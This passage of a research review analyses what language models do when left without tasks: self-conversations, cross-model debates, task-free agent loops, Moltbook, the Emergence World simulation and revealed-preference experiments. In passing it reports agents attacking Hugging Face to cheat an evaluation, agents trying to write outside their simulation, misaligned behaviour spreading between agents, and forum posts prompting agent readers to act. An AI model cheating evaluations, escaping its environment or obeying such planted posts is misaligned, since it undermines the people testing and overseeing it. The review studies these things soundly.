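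One reader questioned the Opus 4.5 runs because the copies seemed to know from the start that they were two AIs. The stated system prompt would not have told them this, and the reader had often seen Claude models fail to work it out unaided. The reader suspected that the researchers had used another prompt, which was still in their code but switched off. The researchers answered the reader's other questions but not this one. One Opus copy had described the set-up as a conversation between two AI instances, which supports the suspicion. If the reader is right, the prompt gave Opus 4.5 an obvious subject that the other models didn't get, and Opus 4.5's talk of self-awareness can't be compared with GPT-5.2's engineering.

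### OLMo at different stages of training

The Allen Institute releases versions of OLMo from different points in its training, so the researchers could see when each kind of ending appeared. During supervised fine-tuning, copies of OLMo repeated empty assistant phrases, and at one checkpoint every conversation became an exact two-step cycle, like the paraphrasing loops. After preference training, the copies wrote programming tutorials and a fantasy story whose plot advanced. Early in reinforcement learning, they discussed physics and gene editing. At a later checkpoint, four of the five conversations became meditative exchanges about being present. In the released model, only two did, and another was still making progress on the Fermi paradox.

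The researchers concluded that OLMo's conversations have no single ending. Five conversations per checkpoint are too few to say more about the meditative endings. If a model had a steady 60 per cent chance of ending a conversation that way, about a third of sets of five conversations would have four or five such endings, and about another third would have two or fewer.

OLMo's conversations became more varied after preference training, which is a larger and more surprising change. In Tulu 3, the same stage of training halved the variety of single answers. The models and measures differ, but a model that gives very similar answers to one prompt can evidently still have varied conversations.

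One of the researchers guessed that long self-conversations gradually undo the assistant's training, so the model behaves more like its base model. The heavy repetition in the early OLMo checkpoints fits this idea, but GPT-5.2's numbered templates don't, because they look like the result of too much post-training.

### When the partner is a different model

Two different models can drift as far as two copies of the same model. When the same researchers paired Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Grok, the two invented a colour that stood for recognition between AIs, wrote a covenant to honour it and performed a rite. Sonnet then broke character to warn that they were only amplifying their own output. Grok agreed in the same ornate style, and the conversation ended in a few repeated symbols.

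In *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?*, another mixed pair, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 (a model from the Chinese company Moonshot), discuss the nature of consciousness in increasingly grand language. The opening message introduced Kimi as another language model, so the first topic is unsurprising, but neither model ever changed the subject, even though they came from different developers.

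*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports a simpler version of the same problem. In most of its 25-turn conversations, the two models began copying each other's last message and continued until the software stopped them. Fifteen conversations avoided this loop, some by wandering off topic.

Mixed pairs may still repeat themselves less than copies do. A reader of the 2026 experiments compressed the transcript files, since repetitive text shrinks more. Files of the leading models talking to copies of themselves shrank by a factor of roughly 9 to 12, and those from mixed pairs by a factor of 3 to 4. However, a file that holds several similar conversations also compresses well, so the difference is only a hint unless the files had the same make-up.

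### Model-specific endpoints in debates

Ko and Geiping ran a more controlled experiment, in which models debated 20 topics, from the death penalty to Pokémon GO. One model's system prompt said it believed an argument in favour, and the other's gave it an argument against. Both saw the same neutral opening, and each debate lasted 20 turns. Seven models debated copies of themselves and, in 16 of the 21 possible pairings, each other. Claude Opus 4.5 debated only itself, for ten turns. The debates between copies served as the baseline for where each model ends up without outside influence.

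The researchers converted every response to an embedding of 384 numbers. Two responses about school uniforms have similar embeddings just because they share a subject, so the researchers subtracted the topic's average embedding from each one. The remainder mostly reflects how a response differs from others on the same topic, for example in tone or framing.

In the self-conversations, the models started in a shared region and moved apart over the turns. They did the same when Ko and Geiping replaced the opposing roles with two neutral "discussants". Some debates were repeated with three random seeds and reached similar regions each time. Both checks rely on two-dimensional plots rather than a statistic.

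To measure how distinct the regions were, Ko and Geiping took the mean squared distance between a model's final responses and those of its nearest rival, and divided it by the model's own spread. All eight models scored above 1, which they interpret as local separation. But this score is above 1 for any data. Let $\mu_A$ be the centre of model A's final responses, and let $W(A)$ be their mean squared distance from it. Deviations from a centre average to zero, so

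$$d^2(A,B)=W(A)+W(B)+\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2$$

$$\frac{d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}=1+\frac{W(B)+\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2}{W(A)}$$

A model compared with an exact copy of its own responses would score 2. Four of the eight models score below 2 against the closest other model.

Ko and Geiping's appendix contains more useful figures. The centroid score measures the rival's distance from the model's centre, which removes the 1 but still includes the rival's spread. Subtracting that spread leaves the squared distance between the two centres, relative to the model's own spread. The F-ratio compares the variation among all the models' centres with the model's own spread.

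| Model | Separation score | Centroid score | Centres only | F-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 3.08 | 1.09 | 4.10 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 2.14 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.31 | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 2.06 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

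Gemini Flash, Qwen and GPT-4o mini have fairly compact regions compared with the distances between models in general. The regions of the other five are more spread out than the models' centres are. These regions may still be separate, because the spread adds up over 384 dimensions while two centres differ along a single line. A classifier that predicted the model from a final response, like the one Kwon and Zou used, would show whether they overlap.

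The paper's closest equivalent to such a test is a silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping final responses by model gave 0.066, which is weak but far above chance, and grouping them by topic gave −0.032. In their conference abstract, Ko and Geiping describe the endpoints as "specific to each model rather than to the topic". Part of that contrast comes from the method, which subtracts each topic's average and so removes most of what would have grouped responses by topic.

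An attractor should also bring different starting points closer together. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank by 40 per cent for Gemini Flash, 37 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 13 per cent for Qwen. It grew for the other five models, including Claude Opus, where it more than doubled. The models do differ in where their debates end, but only the first three show this sign of an attractor.

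### Which model pulls the other

For a mixed pair, Ko and Geiping asked how far each model's final response had moved from its own baseline toward its partner's. On a given topic, let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the models' final responses in self-conversation, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ their final responses when they debate each other. The partnerward pull on A is

$$\alpha_A=\frac{(m_A-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\|s_B-s_A\|^2}$$

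It is 0 if A has not moved toward B's baseline and 1 if A has moved all the way. The dominance of A over B is $\alpha_B-\alpha_A$. Contraction measures how much closer together the two models ended than their baselines were:

$$C=1-\frac{\|m_A-m_B\|}{\|s_A-s_B\|}$$

If model A's baseline is at 0 on a line and model B's is at 10, and they end a debate at 2 and 4 respectively, the pull on A is 0.2 and the pull on B is 0.6. A's dominance is the difference, 0.4. The gap between the models shrinks from 10 to 2, a contraction of 80 per cent.

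Contraction averaged 23.6 per cent, ranging from 68 per cent for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to about zero for Grok with Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average pull of 0.27. Its dominance was about 0.5 over Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, and 0.26 over Grok. Ko and Geiping say it dominated all its partners, but its lead over Qwen was only 0.04, with an interval that includes zero. GPT-4.1 nano appeared the most malleable, with a pull of 0.67, but it debated only GPT-4o mini, another small OpenAI model, so its malleability may be specific to that pair.

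The pull measure also has a bias, because $s_A$ marks both where A starts and where the line to B begins. Suppose B has no influence, and A's final responses simply vary around a centre from run to run. A line from an outlying response of A to one of B's leads partly back toward A's own centre, so an ordinary return to that centre counts as movement toward B. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the run-to-run variances and $D$ is the distance between the centres, the average false pull is roughly

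$$\frac{V_A}{D^2+V_A+V_B}$$

If all three quantities were equal, the measured pull would be about a third even if neither model influenced the other. The published figures seem to include some of this bias. On average, the two pulls in a pair add up to about 0.9, which should bring the models to almost the same point along the line between their baselines. Yet their final responses were still about three quarters as far apart as before, and the rest of that gap lies off the line. Ko and Geiping estimated that ordinary variation across topics would produce 0.75 of the 0.82 units of sideways movement they measured, but they report no such check for the pull. They could remove the bias by taking the starting point from one self-conversation and the line from another.

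The bias makes a model with more variable endings look more malleable. GPT-4.1 nano and Nemotron, which had the largest pulls, also had the largest spreads of the seven models in mixed pairs. Haiku's spread was two to four times that of GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, so the bias should have made Haiku look more malleable than either, if spread across topics reflects variation between runs. Haiku still dominated both, so its influence is probably real.

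Contraction doesn't have this bias, but it can reflect a shared topic rather than a shared manner. The two final responses of a mixed pair come from one conversation, while the baselines come from two. If a debate about phones in schools has moved on to parental consent, both models will be writing about that, even if neither has adopted the other's manner.

### Which habits spread

Scores for individual traits are easier to interpret. Ko and Geiping had GPT-OSS-20B rate every turn, and Haiku stood out for commenting on the conversation itself, which made up about a third of its argumentative moves in self-conversation, compared with 12 per cent for Qwen. When other models debated Haiku, such comments rose by about 15 percentage points on average as a share of their moves. In one debate about banning phones, Haiku asked whether the two had tested their agreement or were just reinforcing it.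 Gemini Flash Lite praised the question and began to reflect on the discussion too. Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini mainly spread flattery to their partners.

Haiku's interruptions resemble Sonnet 4.5 stopping the game with Grok, but they don't always lead back to the subject. In a self-conversation about New Year's resolutions, Haiku announced that it needed to interrupt the pattern so often that the announcements became a new pattern. Claude's quiet endings can appear even after an assigned argument. A debate between copies of Opus 4.5 ended with "Stillness shared" and "Here."

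Debates became friendlier across the models. Rebuttals fell from 16 per cent of argumentative moves in the early turns to 6 per cent in the last ones, while agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1. Positions changed less uniformly. Ko and Geiping gave the models a questionnaire after every turn. In mixed pairs, Gemini, GPT and Qwen mostly drifted toward neutral answers, while Grok kept an extreme position. Grok's two roles also kept disagreeing as their embeddings grew more similar, so similar embeddings do not imply similar opinions.

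A general habit of imitation may explain some of the pull. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) examined real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that the models adapted to their users' style far more than people adapt to each other. If a model treats another model's messages as a user's, it will tend to copy them too. Imitation alone doesn't explain why Haiku copied less than its partners did.

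### From pairs to teams of agents

Developers who want varied ideas from a team of agents might build it from different models. The debates suggest that this helps less than expected if the agents read each other's messages, because one model's habits can spread to the rest. That spread might help a team that agrees too quickly, for example if one agent keeps asking whether anyone has tested the plan. It also means that developers can't predict a team's default by averaging its members' defaults.

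Model size may matter too. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), large, medium and small models from the same family had to settle on a common label. Each agent began with a memory full of its own model's label. In the sample trial shown for each of the seven families, the large model's label won. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the debates Haiku, the small model in its family, dominated Grok 4.1, xAI's flagship.

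Ko and Geiping's prompts called the partner only "the other individual", so the influence presumably came from what the partner wrote. In a real team, agents may also know which model they are talking to. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of a peer's identity from the effect of what it says. A model sees seven peers agree on a wrong answer, and the researchers vary only whether the prompt assigns those peers to the model's own group or family. For joint decisions, *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) proposes a measure of influence that corrects for random variation and each model's existing bias. Measurements of the pull toward a partner need the same kind of correction.

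Models can also influence each other's conduct. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had models play conversational games in which selfish choices compete with cooperative ones. They found that misaligned behaviour spread between players over several turns. Repeating the system prompt was not enough to prevent this and often made it worse. Occasional reminders of the model's original traits worked better. Someone running a team of agents therefore can't assume that restating the instructions will keep each agent to its role.

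The games are closer to agents' work than the debates are, because a player has to choose something. A debater has no tools, so nothing from outside interrupts the exchange of compliments. Debaters are also given a topic and a side, and players, like the models in the label experiments, choose from a fixed set of options. An agent that has picked up Haiku's habit of commenting on the discussion might spend more time reviewing the team's plan, or it might write the same code with more remarks. To find out which, researchers would have to give a mixed team a loosely defined job, replace one of the models, and compare the subtasks that the remaining agents choose.

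## Agents running without a task

An agent with tools and a memory can start a project, keep notes on it and return to it later, whereas two models in conversation have only each other's messages to respond to. Leaving such an agent without instructions therefore shows more directly which goals a model picks for itself. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) did this with six commercial models.

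### A loop with no assignment

Szeider started from ReAct, a common agent loop that stops once the model has finished its task, but he gave his agents no task. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a reflection and a plan, and the software began the next cycle with that text.

The agents had two kinds of tools. A memory let them store, read, search and delete notes that lasted from one cycle to the next. A messaging tool let them write to a human operator, whose reply came back as the result of the tool call. The operator never wrote first. The agents could not run code. The software warned an agent when its reflections became too similar to each other, but this rarely happened in runs this short.

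Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run. Every cycle opened with the same system prompt, which included "You have no external task and can do what you want." Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three groups. In seven, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it like an engineer. In four, it formed hypotheses about its own thinking and tested them. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

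| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself | Messages to operator per run | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 | 0.2 |

In one o3 run, for example, the agent chose to build a knowledge base. It spent the first two cycles starting on ant colonies, including an algorithm in which simulated ants mark good routes with pheromone so that others follow them. By the fifth cycle it had proposed a "negative pheromone" to steer ants away from bad routes and written pseudocode for it. It spent the next two cycles on the mathematics of a toy network with two edges, working out when the system would settle and when it would oscillate. It also noticed that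 negative pheromone could serve as a soft shield against dangerous actions in reinforcement learning. In cycles eight and nine it planned a test of this idea and wrote the Python program. It couldn't run the program, so it spent the last cycle tracing the code in a thought experiment, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

That is much more persistence than the pairs of Claude models showed when they invented small tasks for themselves, which they dropped within a few turns. The difference may lie in the models, or reading its own plan at the start of every cycle could give an agent a reason to carry on.

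Ant colonies are a standard example of emergence, in which simple parts produce complex behaviour. The Gemini and Opus runs that Szeider recounts in detail also reached emergence. Gemini chose it as its first topic and applied it to itself. Opus came to it through Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules, and took up the question of whether its own intentions were emergent. Three models from three companies thus reached the same subject but did quite different things with it. Szeider picked these runs as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common the subject was, but they are a good example of why favourite topics should be counted separately from favourite kinds of goal.

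Szeider then had all six models take over each of the 18 histories as if it were their own and rate how much conscious experience they had, from 1 to 10. GPT-5, o3 and Grok rated their own histories at 1, while Gemini and Sonnet rated theirs at 8.3 on average. Grok gave Sonnet's histories an average of 9.3. The raters agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.23. Szeider reports that the three groups didn't predict the ratings, but his averages suggest that they may have, at least slightly. Across all raters, the histories of GPT-5, o3 and Grok averaged between 2.5 and 3.4, and those of the three models that mostly turned inward averaged between 4.7 and 7.1. The ratings measure how a transcript reads to a model and are not evidence of experience.

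### How stable the split is

The models probably differ. Shuffling the 18 labels at random among the runs would give three or more models three matching labels each only about 1.2 per cent of the time. Szeider calls the behaviour of some models deterministic, but three runs each are too few to show that. A model that built projects only 37 per cent of the time would do so in all three runs about one time in twenty.

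The low temperatures make matching runs even less informative. Suppose a model's first move decides how the run will go, and at a temperature of 1 the model picks philosophy 60 per cent of the time and projects 40 per cent. At a temperature of 0.2 the split becomes 88 to 12, and the chance that three runs match rises from 28 to 69 per cent. But temperature can't fully explain whether runs match, because Grok ran at 0 and its runs still landed in all three groups. Something else must have varied between them, perhaps the operator's replies or tiny numerical differences on the servers.

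The prompt is also not entirely neutral. It describes an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that exists in cycles, keeps a database of memories and ends each cycle with a private note to itself. The model's own odd situation is therefore the only concrete subject it has to write about, much as it was for the copies of Claude that knew they were talking to another AI. The prompt also requires the agent to "proactively choose what to explore", which rules out doing nothing, although an agent that simply stopped after one cycle would have been informative. Since all six models read the same prompt, it can't explain why GPT-5 built things while Opus philosophised, but a different prompt might have produced a different ranking.

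The operator clearly influenced the agent in the Gemini run. When the agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see "what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate whatever interests them". The agent then picked emergence as its topic. The operator approved its definition, gave examples and mentioned the controversy over emergence in AI, and the agent began treating itself as a case of emergence. Later it predicted that it would start cycle nine by messaging the operator about predictability. Instead, it read its stored description of itself and wrote that it had felt a pull to ground itself in its identity. In the Opus run, the operator remarked that their exchange was "not an infinite game since I'm mortal", and the agent focused its closing reflections on finitude.

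The three models that wrote to the operator most were also the ones that turned to philosophical questions about themselves. Philosophy may lead an agent to ask more questions, or a sympathetic human may encourage more philosophy, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

Some runs could also be classified differently. Grok's project was a simulation of emotions, which Szeider says had philosophical undertones. If it were classed as philosophy, only OpenAI's models would count as having built projects. Szeider also observed that no agent asked for more capabilities or complained about its limits. This is weak evidence about what agents want, because none had an assigned goal that more capabilities would have served.

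A replication should run each model at its default temperature at least thirty times. Thirty matching runs out of thirty would put the true rate above about 90 per cent. It should use several prompts, including one that doesn't mention cycles or exploration, and answer every message to the operator with the same bland reply. People who don't know which model produced each transcript should sort them. Above all, the replication should vary the tools. An agent with only a notebook can plan a project but never finish one, so even the o3 run is closer to a default in text than it first appears. The free-time sessions in the next section gave models tools but no task. The largest experiments with 2026 models put agents in groups, which makes it harder to tell what any one model would have done alone.

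### The AI Village and Moltbook

In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed one such group, the AI Village, day by day as an outside observer. The Village is a project of the research initiative AI Digest and began with four agents. Each agent has memory files and its own virtual computer, and the agents communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. They can do far more than Szeider's agents could, and they have been running for over a year.

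The organisers gave the agents a shared goal, so the Village mostly shows how agents work out the details of an aim that somebody else chose. When the organisers leave the goal open, the situation is closer to Szeider's, but the agents all read the same chat. If one proposes a project and three join in, only the first has made an independent choice, and the debates in the previous section showed how readily models come to agree. To count independent choices, the organisers would have to collect each agent's proposal before it saw the others'.

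Moltbook, a much larger case, is a forum modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are meant only to watch. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents and treats every participant as an agent. That assumption is doubtful because, according to early reporting cited in *Let There Be Claws* (2026), the site did little or nothing to check whether an agent or a person was operating an account. The security company Wiz called Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control" in a report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

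*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate the agents' own output from human steering using the timing of posts, on the assumption that software wakes an agent on a schedule while a person steps in at irregular moments. The measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts, divided by the average gap. An account that posts every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also averages four hours, but scores 1.3. The researchers treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as under human influence.

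They then grouped 226,938 posts into 158 clusters by meaning. Posts from the human-influenced accounts were concentrated in promotion and spam, and some clusters contained nothing else. Posts from the autonomous accounts were spread more evenly over technical, philosophical and social subjects. Much of what looked strangest or most commercial on Moltbook may therefore be weak evidence of what models do by themselves, and the remaining posts show no single favourite topic.

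However, timing shows when a person intervened, not who chose the subject. An owner could tell an agent once to be a mystic, and the agent would post about consciousness on a regular schedule. An agent that posts only when something catches its attention could look as if a person were directing it. To measure the agents' own leanings, researchers would also need the owners' instructions.

Moltbook agents also interact less than the size of the site suggests. In the network that *The Moltbook Illusion* examined, only 1.09 per cent of connections ran both ways, compared with 20 to 30 per cent on typical human networks. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the top tenth of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the posting is social interaction at all or largely a performance of it. The agents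 could plausibly be imitating Reddit, since language models are trained on a great deal of it and Moltbook closely resembles it.

The religion that agents founded on the forum Moltbook shows how hard it can be to separate the influences on them. According to *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026), the word "crustafarian", meaning a follower of that religion, spread to more than 521 agents in over 80 subforums. Conversations on Moltbook don't change the models' weights, so the word could only spread through text that agents read.

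Nobody can tell from the posts alone whether a spiritual default, like the one suggested by Claude's conversations with itself, contributed to the religion, because there are other possible influences. The crustacean theme comes from the name of the site, Moltbook, and the agent software it grew up around, known as Moltbot and OpenClaw. The religion's name also echoes "Pastafarian", the name for followers of a parody religion that has been an internet joke for two decades. And people may have been controlling some of the accounts.

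Antikythera's *Agentic AI’s Emergent Phenomenological Lexicon* collects terms that Moltbook agents coined for their own experience. Szeider's more philosophical agents also coined such terms, including "cognitive parallax" and "memory topology". Finding the habit in both places makes it more likely that it comes from the models rather than from Moltbook. However, a collection of striking examples doesn't show how often agents write this way.

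*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* also cites a study in which 18.4 per cent of Moltbook posts contained language that prompts the reader to act. This may be the most relevant count for the goals that agents choose. Most readers on a human forum scroll past such posts, but an agent might treat one as an instruction. A goal that looked self-chosen would then have come from another agent. The percentage doesn't measure how many readers acted on the posts.

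### The dialect in the news

On 15 September 2026, Robert Booth reported in the Guardian that AI agents were talking in a strange mixture of poetry and technical jargon. His article drew on work by Emergence AI, a lab in New York, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026). The lab's simulation, *Emergence World*, lets agents run for weeks to study drift and social effects that short tests miss.

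The dialect comes from the simulation's second season, which put 80 agents into eight towns for 16 days. Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth used a mix of models. The agents held roles, earned and spent a currency, voted on a constitution and had more than 120 tools, including web browsing and code execution. Unlike the first season, the second had an economy with a central bank, a market for attention and a reputation system.

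The agents' phrases had fairly definite meanings. Claude agents used "name-first" for taking personal responsibility for a claim, and OpenAI agents used "clean null" for a verified absence of a signal. "Cold read", meaning a check by someone with no stake in the result, appeared 1,472 times in the mixed town. An odd sentence in the article, about "a paper that ate three cold hands", describes a document that survived three independent reviews. SmarterArticles calls these phrases compression rather than a secret code, which seems right.

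ИноСМИ's *Эксперты бьют тревогу* (2026), a Russian translation of the article, shows that its most cryptic strings come from logs of OpenAI agents that had found a shared message board and attacked the company Hugging Face. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, explains that the agents were being evaluated and attacked the company to try to cheat on an evaluation. Their shorthand is therefore evidence about agents with assigned work, not idle ones.

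Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, said in Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) that nobody had instructed the agents to invent a language. That's true, but the agents had plenty to name in the towns. "Name-first" and "cold read" are both about whom to trust, and so is "the ledger remembers", which Mistral agents used to warn that past behaviour would count against an agent. Such phrases are obviously useful to agents with a reputation to lose.

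The phrase "The ledger remembers" appeared more than 5,000 times. If the ten agents in the Mistral town wrote all of these, each used it an average of about 31 times a day. At that rate, it looks more like the stock phrases that take over other loops than like useful vocabulary.

In the early days of the runs, human reviewers reportedly could not follow about 55 per cent of the Gemini agents' messages, around 50 per cent of OpenAI's, over 40 per cent of Claude's and about 20 per cent of DeepSeek's. The Qwen and Mistral agents stayed mostly readable. These figures are weak evidence for ranking the models, because Emergence ran each town only once, as Baronchelli points out, and the ten agents in a town read each other's messages all day, so they aren't independent samples. One early message with a catchy metaphor could have led a whole town to write this way.

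The models' ordinary style probably contributes too. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that frontier models overuse rare word sequences, inanimate subjects and nouns turned into verbs, though models differ considerably. A paper that eats hands is an inanimate subject, and a DeepSeek agent's "valve that can't be ghosted" uses a noun as a verb. To show that living in a town made the language harder to follow, Emergence would need to compare these messages with ones the same models wrote alone.

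Mixing models may reduce the jargon. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) mentions that agents adopted less slang when different models took part. Perhaps agents built on the same model share associations and can follow an obscure metaphor without explanation, while agents built on different models would need it explained. This is a guess about a single case, since only one town had a mix of models.

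Controlled experiments reveal more about causes. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents with different information handled a simulated emergency under a limit on how much they could write. Sufficiently capable models developed new, non-English languages when they had both this limit and a review stage afterwards. Newcomers could learn these languages, sometimes even when their own model was too weak to create one. The setting can therefore produce a dialect, and a model that never shows one in conversation may not have had to keep its messages short.

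Baronchelli also co-wrote *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), which followed new names through 2,557,395 messages in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few caught on. Those that did spread mostly to agents near the one that coined them, and shorter names did better in the towns and on the network. In follow-up experiments, separate populations settled on different names, which is strong evidence that the particular words came about by chance. The agents' readiness to coin names is a better candidate for a default, since it appeared in every setting.

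The names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. A dialect could therefore affect what agents work on, because a proposal with a short, familiar name is easier to bring up again than one that needs a paragraph of explanation. But a name may also spread because its project is popular. In one town, a burst of naming followed the agents' attempt to write outside their simulation.

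## Experiments in which models choose their tasks

When several agents share a chat, it is hard to tell whose idea a project was. A simpler way to see what one model tends to choose is to offer it two tasks and have it start work on the one it picks. This measures a revealed preference, which is a disposition to choose one option over another, shown by choices the model acts on. The term comes from economics and does not imply that the model enjoys its work.

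Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied paraphrasing loops, ran three experiments of this kind on 20 models from ten providers in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They also recorded what the same models did when given no options, so readers can compare what the models produce by default with what they choose.

### Free essays and free time

Each model wrote 20 essays in response to a prompt that let it choose any topic, format and style. Llama 3.3 70B then labelled the tone of each essay. It labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative". The next most common labels were "whimsical" (19 essays) and "lyrical" (17).

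The models agreed much less on a subject than on a mood, though Wang and colleagues call the overlap in themes remarkable convergence. Memory was the main theme of 38 essays, less than a tenth of the total, and attention was the main theme of 28. Silence, stillness and imperfection were also popular. The researchers' software merged similar themes with a target of 25 categories, and if it reached that target, an even spread would have put 16 essays in each.

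Part of that mood may come from the request, as with Korpman's monologues, because an invitation to write about anything suggests a personal essay. The study has no human essays for comparison. Informational writing was rare there, whereas some models produced a lot of programming and mathematics in response to Kwon and Zou's template-free prompts.

In a second setting, each model had 20 sessions of up to ten turns on an empty virtual machine, where it could run commands, search the web, read pages and end the session. Unlike Szeider's task-free agents, these models could run the programs they wrote. The prompt began "You have some free time." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended toward mathematical pictures, such as Mandelbrot sets, Conway's Game of Life and patterns built from text characters. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3 often got confused by the tools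 and quit early.

The models wrote contemplative text by default, but they did not turn to contemplative activities once they had tools. The contrast is less clear than Wang and colleagues suggest, because they compared the essays mainly by tone and the sessions by type of activity. Essays on memory and silence therefore count as alike, while a Mandelbrot set and a news article count as different. The setting also favours some activities. A Mandelbrot set takes only a few lines of code and gives an attractive result at once, so it may just be the usual response to an empty terminal.

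More capable models made more tool calls and took more turns in their free time. Across the 20 models, the correlation with a general capability index was 0.65 for tool calls per session and 0.66 for turns. If weak models gave up in confusion, that alone would produce some of this pattern.

### Turning choices into scores

For the forced choices, Wang and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every option a score and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters. On the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, the probability that a model picks option A over option B is

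$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}}$$

Suppose question A has a score of 150 and question B a score of −50. The gap is 200, and $10^{-200/400}$ is about 0.316, so the model should pick A in 1/1.316, or 76 per cent, of trials. With a gap of zero, it should pick each question equally often, and with a gap of 600, it should pick the higher-scoring one 97 per cent of the time. The fitting software starts from the choices a model made and estimates the scores that would make those choices most likely.

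Many models also favour either the first or the second option listed. The fit accounts for this by adding one number per model to the gap between the options' scores. If a model favours the first option by 100 points, it picks A in 85 per cent of trials when A comes first and 64 per cent when A comes second.

The real position biases were often much larger than that. On professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points, enough to pick it about 89 per cent of the time even if the other option's score were 600 points higher. Models that reasoned before answering had average biases of about 100 points in either direction. Models that didn't reason averaged 230 points on questions and 417 on professional tasks. The scores below are corrected for position bias, but when that bias is huge, a model's choices give little information about anything else.

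### Questions built from free writing

The experiment that connects models' defaults to their choices used questions from Quora. Wang and colleagues started with 537,360 questions, had a language model sort and screen 40,000 of them, and picked 180 by hand, 20 in each of nine categories such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. They added 20 synthetic "leisure" questions, which they made by giving Llama 3.3 70B some of the models' free essays and asking for a question that could have prompted each one. For example, an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi became a question about what was so special about fungi.

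Each model saw 900 pairs of questions from different categories and answered the one it preferred from each pair. Leisure scored highest for nearly every model, often by hundreds of points, followed by requests for concept explanations and troubleshooting. Product recommendations and ethical judgments had strongly negative scores for all 20 models. The researchers conclude that models prefer tasks whose answers resemble what they write by default. If they are right, what a model writes by default predicts which task it chooses and then does, a link that the previous experiments could not show.

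However, a language model wrote every leisure question and people wrote all the others, so models might simply prefer questions in a language model's style. This is plausible because a separate analysis in the same study found that models prefer well-written questions.

The researchers tried to remove this difference, according to the paper's appendix. They showed Llama eight real Quora questions each time, told it to sound like a real person, and randomly varied the length, grammar, capitalisation and structure. The fungi question is entirely in lower case and includes the phrase "all this cool stuff". The person who picked the real questions rejected any with grammatical problems or unclear phrasing. If anything, the leisure questions may have been less polished, so polish alone is unlikely to explain a gap of hundreds of points.

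The synthetic questions could still have had other advantages. Each came from an essay that a model had already written, so a fluent answer already existed. A real question may rest on a false premise or need details that the asker left out.

Researchers could settle this with a control that puts other kinds of text through the same process. They could collect models' answers to real questions about topics such as relationships and broken laptops, have Llama write a new question for each answer under the same style instructions, and have models choose between those questions and the leisure questions. If models still preferred the leisure questions by as much, the content would be responsible. If models chose synthetic relationship questions far more often than real ones, much of the effect would come from how the questions were made.

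The appendix doesn't include this control. It mentions 260 synthetic questions written for the analysis of question features, but the released data contain only 494 questions derived from Quora and the 20 leisure questions, so it seems the other synthetic questions were dropped. A statistical correction can't separate the two explanations in the main experiment either, because every synthetic question there was also a leisure question.

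The content can also be read in two ways. The fungi question asks for an explanation of a concept, and real requests for explanations already ranked second. Perhaps models favor abstract, explanatory questions in which nobody has much at stake, and also write about such things when free to, with little connection between the two.

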